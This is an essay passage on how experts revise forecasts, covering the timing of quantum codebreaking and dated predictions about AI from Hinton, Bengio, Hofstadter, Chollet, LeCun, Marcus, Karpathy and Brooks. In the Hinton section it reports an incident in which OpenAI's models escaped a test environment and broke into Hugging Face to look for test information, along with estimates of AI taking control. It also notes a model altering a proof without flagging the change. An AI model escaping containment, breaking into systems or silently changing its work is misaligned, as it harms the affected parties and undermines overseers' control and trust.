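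Switching is slow even when people know about the danger. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, yet the designers of Bitcoin in 2009 and Ethereum in 2015 both chose cryptography that it can break. Gidney calls this "a massive societal blunder", while granting that official standards for safer methods didn't exist until 2024. The switch is further along for encrypted messages, and by January 2025 a third of the connections to websites hosted by Cloudflare, a large internet company, used the new methods.

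Hurrying also has drawbacks. The new signatures are much larger, and Valsorda had wanted time to redesign systems around them. Requiring both an old and a new signature would help if someone found a way to break the new kind with an ordinary computer, which nobody has proved impossible. He now advises against requiring both, and accepts that risk because he considers the risk from quantum computers greater.

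Others support the same action while holding different beliefs. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, backed Google's decision to replace its vulnerable encryption by 2029. According to a reader who quotes him in the comments on Schneier (2026), he did so because being able to change encryption easily is always good, not because he expected a useful quantum computer by then. A migration date is therefore weak evidence of when the person who set it expects a useful quantum computer.

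The warnings in April 2026 are also weaker evidence than they look, because they were not all independent judgements. Valsorda cited Aaronson, who was relaying what hardware experts had told him. EFF's *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) says Google moved its deadline because of the two papers, one of them Google's own. On a mailing list for another encryption program, Robert Hansen wrote that two of the three pillars of his projections were beginning to crack, and jman (2026), in *Post-quantum defaults*, answered a request for his reasons by linking to Valsorda's article.

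Aaronson says openly that he leans towards late dates for useful applications and early dates for codebreaking. He thinks humility calls for this because the more harmful mistake is guessing too early in the first case and too late in the second. This is sensible advice for someone deciding when to replace encryption, but anyone estimating when the machine will probably arrive should treat his codebreaking warning as deliberately early and give more weight to the surveyed experts.

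Public estimates may also become less informative. In December 2025 Aaronson predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of the computing resources needed to break real encryption, as physicists had stopped publishing on fission by 1940. Three months later Google withheld its new method for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography and published only a mathematical proof that it had one. Governments may be ahead of public research. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, showed that more than a decade ago the US National Security Agency had an $80 million programme that included research on quantum attacks. In 2025 Bernstein's median guess was that secret efforts were three years ahead of public ones.

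## AI researchers who moved their dates and those who did not

AI has surprised researchers several times since 2015, and many have said publicly why they did or didn't change their minds. The first surprise came in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Go is a useful case because some programmers had given estimates beforehand.

### Ten years to a Go champion

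A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, partly by adding up the value of the pieces. This doesn't work in Go. A player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and the value of a stone depends on all the others, so nobody knew how to write the scoring rule. Around 2005 programmers found a method that doesn't need one, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays a position out to the end many times with random moves and counts the wins. If it wins 73% of the games after move A and 54% after move B, it rates A higher. By 2014 the best programs were strong amateurs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, and one had beaten a top professional with a four-stone head start.

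In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote that program, told Wired that a machine might win without a head start in "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduces the passage. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the programmers behind the IEEE Spectrum article, thought such a win might come soon, though ten years earlier he had not expected to live to see one.

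In October 2015, 17 months after Coulom's remark, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, five games to none. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain that the program added two neural networks to Monte Carlo search. DeepMind trained the first on 30 million moves by strong players, until it could predict a human's next move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. The second learned from games the program played against itself to estimate who was winning, providing the scoring rule nobody had known how to write. In *Game Over*, a message to other Go programmers on the day of the announcement, Coulom (2016) called the second network the most original idea. Hideki Kato replied that he had once imagined such a network but hadn't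 thought anyone could train it in practice, and he was surprised by how much computing power Google had.

The programmers had therefore known what Go programs lacked, but they had underestimated how well a network could learn it and how much someone would spend. Comments under the 2014 blog post show the same thing. One reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, which is roughly what DeepMind did. Another dismissed this as buzzwords, and even the first reader didn't expect it to match the best programs. A third thought ten years was about right, but said the date was hard to predict because so little money went into Go research.

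Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess machine Deep Blue, had also predicted that mastering Go would take about ten years, but he said so in 2007, so his date was nearly perfect. He was wrong about the method, however. He thought Monte Carlo methods would not "play a significant role", and AlphaGo relied on them.

People have since made the computer's win at Go sound more surprising. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years", but Coulom had qualified his forecast with "maybe". If he meant a steady one-in-ten chance each year, the chance of a win within 17 months was about 14%, so he may just have been unlucky. Lisy (2016), in *AI technologies hit the Go World*, wrote that most people had expected the win five to ten years later than it came, but he was writing after the event.

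### What one game should have changed

*AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that after Fan Hui's defeat, Schaeffer still expected Lee to win in March and compared the program to a child prodigy who lacked experience. Lee had predicted he would win 5–0, and reportedly changed this to 4–1 after learning how AlphaGo worked, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues*. Both gave too little weight to the five months the program had to improve. Michael Markefka made a better argument in the mailing-list discussion that Coulom started. He doubted that Google would have arranged such a public match unless it was confident of winning.

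How far researchers should have moved their dates for other problems depended on why they had thought those problems hard. Anyone who believed a machine could never learn the kind of judgement people call intuition should have changed their mind. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. A robot that helps someone out of bed has none of these advantages. A sensible researcher in 2016 would have brought forward the dates for problems that a computer can simulate and score, and barely moved the date for the robot.

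That division has held up fairly well. Mathematics, where Lean can check a proof automatically, has moved very fast, while Brooks reported in mid-2026 that nobody had solidly demonstrated a robot doing even one of the care tasks on his list. But a forecast based on it would have missed the biggest surprise of the following decade, which was that chatbots came early even though conversation has no exact rules and no winner. They came early because predicting the next word in huge amounts of text taught them far more than most researchers expected.

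### Hinton's dates

Geoffrey Hinton was one of the researchers who did much of the early work on neural networks. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He wrote online that week that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

Hinton's main reason was a comparison between computers and brains. He had assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would improve them, but he came to suspect that digital systems had an advantage the brain could never match. Many copies of one network can learn from different data and then share what each has learned. Bengio, explaining Hinton's argument, says that speech carries about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange knowledge many orders of magnitude faster.

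Around New Year 2026 Hinton told CNN that he was "probably more worried" than in 2023 because AI had progressed even faster than he had thought, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. Landymore, in *Godfather of AI Warns That It Will Replace Many More Jobs*, reports that Hinton also cited a trend in which the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a system that can manage five-hour tasks would need five doublings, or just under three years, to manage 160-hour tasks, which are about a month's work. The trend is more useful than his dates because anyone can check each year whether it still holds.

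In November 2026 he estimated that AI would become smarter than people in three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). His 2023 range ran from 2028 to 2043, and the new one runs from late 2029 to 2036. The far end has moved seven years closer, but the near end is slightly later, which is odd because he says progress has been faster than he expected. He probably doesn't intend either range to be that precise.

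Many headlines that month attributed a much earlier date to Hinton, but he was passing on the view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. Hinton had said that he was used to frightening people with "within 10 years", but that Christiano was now saying "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which Hinton found terrifying. His remarks are therefore not independent support for Christiano's view. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) has the fullest version of them.

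It is also unclear what "this stuff" meant. Hinton had been talking about AI becoming smarter than people, but Christiano's lecture in Toronto that week was about AI taking control from them. Christiano saw a "high risk" of this within three years. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the same period at 15%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In the lecture he compared the odds to a coin toss, but only if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened, so this doesn't show whether he had raised his estimate since September. His evidence was a public incident from July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for information about the test. The incident is a good reason to worry about controlling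 such systems, but it is weak evidence for any particular date.

Hinton has also set a date too early. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists were still in short supply in 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. The timing mattered because he had told people to act on it.

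He has now made another prediction that people can check soon. He told the Guardian that an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl could happen in 2026 or 2027, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026). His examples were an attack that caused serious power cuts or stopped the financial system for a week. Because he gave no probability, the absence of such an accident by the end of 2027 would not prove him wrong, but it should count slightly against him.

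### Bengio's essay

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio wrote that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood the argument, but it had not changed his view of his own work, partly because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent.

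When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how seldom it failed. GPT-4 reasoned better still, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He had also worked for over two years on a method he hoped would supply the deliberate reasoning such models lacked. More computing seemed to have closed part of the gap, and his own method might close the rest, so he could no longer justify his earlier estimate that human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

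If he split the remaining 10% equally, he gave human-level AI about a 5% chance of arriving before August 2028 and the same chance of arriving after 2043. His numbers match those Hinton gave three months earlier, and he cites a talk Hinton gave that May, so the two estimates were probably not independent.

Much of Bengio's essay is about how hard it was to change his mind. He had built his identity around doing something useful, and wrote that it was "painful to face the idea" that he might have contributed to something very destructive. He thought about his 20-month-old grandson. He had thoughts of catastrophe, and some days he wished he could "just brush them away". TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his first response to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. But he rejected a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, because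 he had never said that.

Yoshua Bengio has continued to warn of AI's dangers, including in an April 2025 talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. That year he also launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and depends on donors who take the danger seriously.

### Hofstadter's lost belief

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. As late as June 2022, Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave absurd answers to absurd questions with no awareness that anything was wrong.

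A year later he told the YouTube channel Game Thinking TV that he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and now feared they would soon overtake it. He said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". The prospect depressed him, and he thought about it almost every day.

Douglas Hofstadter was already afraid of AI before ChatGPT. His former student Melanie Mitchell writes that he told engineers at a Google meeting in 2014 that he was terrified. He was then worried less about when AI would arrive than about how. He had spent his life arguing that minds are subtle and deep, and he would find it humiliating if simple methods and a lot of data were enough to match them. Part of what he gave up in 2023 was this belief about minds, which might have been wrong even if human-level AI were still a century away.

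He still had a low opinion of AI writing, and in July 2023 he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him. The complaint was consistent with his alarm, since a system can imitate one person's style badly and still be improving quickly.

Accounts like these are good evidence that the people who gave them were sincere, but not evidence about dates, because a mistaken revision can be as painful to make as a correct one. Bengio was not believing what he wanted to believe, since he says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". But frightened people can also overcorrect, as Hahn did at Farm Hall when he decided that the Americans were fifty years ahead. Bengio warned that both sides, himself included, were subject to bias.

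### Chollet and his own test

François Chollet revised his view after systems began to pass a test he had designed. In 2019, while at Google, he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle is new, so memorised answers should not help. Chollet thought that language models mostly memorised, and for years their scores were consistent with this view. The best OpenAI models scored 0% in 2020 and 5% in 2024.

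In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, or 87.5% with far more computing power. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called this a surprising and important jump and wrote that people should revise their beliefs about what AI could do. He thought o3 had succeeded because it searched through many lines of reasoning while working on each puzzle, which earlier models didn't do. He had said before the result that something like this search was missing, which makes his explanation less likely to be an excuse.

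François Chollet said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it would score under 30% on the next version of his ARC-AGI test. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored about 3%. By August 2025 Chollet had shortened his estimate for general intelligence from about ten years to about five, saying that models could now adapt to new problems.

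Chollet had written that he would accept that AGI had arrived when nobody could make up tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 brought that point closer, at least for puzzle games. His interests conflict, because ARC Prize gets attention when a model does well on its tests, while Ndea, the company he co-founded in 2025, is developing a different approach to AI.

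### LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that no system trained only on text will reach human-level intelligence. On a podcast in January 2022, he gave the example that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer a question about this correctly. He was wrong about the example, but his broader claim could still be true, because a model can answer questions about tables without being able to plan how to clear one.

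At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. Late that year he left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what happens in physical surroundings. Investors put about $1 billion into it in 2026. Starting the company suggests that he believes his prediction, but he also stands to gain if others believe it.

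Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. He was right that such systems would go on making things up, but they improved in many other ways. He has since made his claims easier to check. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would fail at least three of five tests by 2029. One test was to translate any mathematical proof from ordinary language into a form a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra's translation of the Navier–Stokes proof comes close to passing, although Bastounis and colleagues found that Astra can change an argument without flagging the change.

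Marcus made another bet in December 2024, with Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus's confidence is hard to infer from the terms, because they favour him as long as he thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short. For the bet to favour Brundage, he had to be more than 91% sure that AI would succeed.

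In July 2025 Gary Marcus argued that new models did better because they could run ordinary computer code, and that this supported his old view that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules. He has a point, but his 2022 article was titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and many readers took him to mean that progress would slow down. He should say how much of that prediction he still believes. In December 2025 he predicted that nobody would build artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027.

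Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI able to do a person's job was about a decade away. He had seen a nearly perfect self-driving demonstration around 2014 and then watched how long the remaining work took. He said each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing a 20-step job without a mistake from 12% to 82%.

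In the same interview he said that coding agents had been little help on his latest project. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand in November to leaving 80% of it to agents in December. He called it the biggest change to how he worked in some twenty years. He had promptly revised his view of what AI could do, and in specific terms, but he didn't say whether this changed his estimate of a decade. He could reasonably have kept that estimate, since programming is one of the easiest jobs for a computer to check.

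### Brooks's yearly scores

Rodney Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every January, and none of the others has kept a record like it. He has never changed the predictions' wording and has promised to continue scoring them until 2050. He judges that he has done well but been slightly too optimistic, though many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He also keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. By his standard, none of the eighteen whose dates have passed was correct.

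He reports having been too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others. He expected a conversational assistant with a long memory to be in use by 2025, and thinks nobody has built one. He expected sub-orbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies has paused its flights and the other is still building new vehicles. He did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times by 2026. He also leaves out subjects he doesn't understand. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, then decided he had no basis for it.

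Brooks grades his own predictions, sometimes generously. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. But he explains in the same article that language models are built from deep neural networks, so they are hardly beyond deep learning. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

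In 2018 Rodney Brooks wrote that a robot taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major city would come no earlier than 2032. He says Waymo has offered something that "looks and feels like this" since about 2024, but he doesn't count it as a miss because people help the cars remotely. He now accepts remote help for his forecast about fifty cities, where doing so could not hurt his score. Accepting it for the 2032 forecast would have meant that he was wrong by eight years. Readers can see this difference only because Brooks publishes the wording of his forecasts and his reasons for scoring them as he does, and most forecasters publish neither.

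Brooks has a commercial interest too. His company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and republishes his forecasts on its website as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*. He describes Waymo's remote helpers and says in the same post that his own robots need none and "just work". He and Marcus helped to found the company in 2019, so they are less independent as sceptics than they look.

### The five tests on both sides

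The tests for a credible revision also work for people who have not changed their position, if applied to the smaller claims those people have changed or had to defend.

| Researcher | Earlier view | Later view | Weakest point in these statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more | 3 to 10 years (2026) | No probability, and nothing that would reverse it |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, 90% sure (2023) | Nothing that would reverse it |
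| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years | Soon, with no date | Little on how the new systems changed the date |
| Chollet | About ten years | About five years (2025) | No probability |
| LeCun | Text alone is not enough (2022) | The same, with language models sidelined by 2030 | No probability |
| Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall (2022) | No general intelligence by the end of 2027 | Unclear how much of the old claim he has dropped |
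| Karpathy | A decade, with poor coding agents (October 2025) | Agents write most of his code (January 2026) | Unclear whether the decade has changed |
| Brooks | Dated list (2018) | Mostly the same list | No probabilities, and he scores himself |

Bengio explains his revision best, and he is the only one who attached a probability to his date. Brooks has the best written record. Few of the researchers say what would change their minds, and those who do include both people who moved their dates and people who did not. Chollet gave a condition, and Marcus put up money.

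### What they actually disagree about

These researchers' dates overlap, though newspapers tend to divide them into alarmists and sceptics. Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, within the ranges Hinton and Bengio have given. He mainly disagrees with them about what happens next. He expects AI to spread gradually and economic growth to continue at about its usual 2% a year, while they think the same technology could escape human control.

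Other arguments are about what systems can do now. Brooks writes that a language model gives "something that sounds like an answer", whereas Bengio was struck by how often the answers were good. Tests whose answers are kept secret can settle much of this, and since 2023 the results have mostly supported Bengio. They have not settled whether a robot can learn to use its hands from data, and Brooks's doubts about that have held up better.

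Nobody can tell from a test score what should follow from a capability. Jensen Huang, formerly the head of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster was "not grounded on science", Freedom Bunker reports. Huang is right that nobody has calculated such a figure from data, but a figure near zero would have the same problem. He also made his fortune selling the chips that AI runs on. Hinton has a book coming out and a new documentary about him, but he also gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Portfolio reports that he doesn't think disaster is inevitable and believes AI could also bring great abundance.

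Both sides also explain their opponents' views psychologically. Bengio thinks people dismiss the danger because it is painful to face. Brooks thinks people believe technology now spreads faster because of a "will to believe" that their own time is special. Either explanation could be correct whether human-level AI is three years away or fifty.
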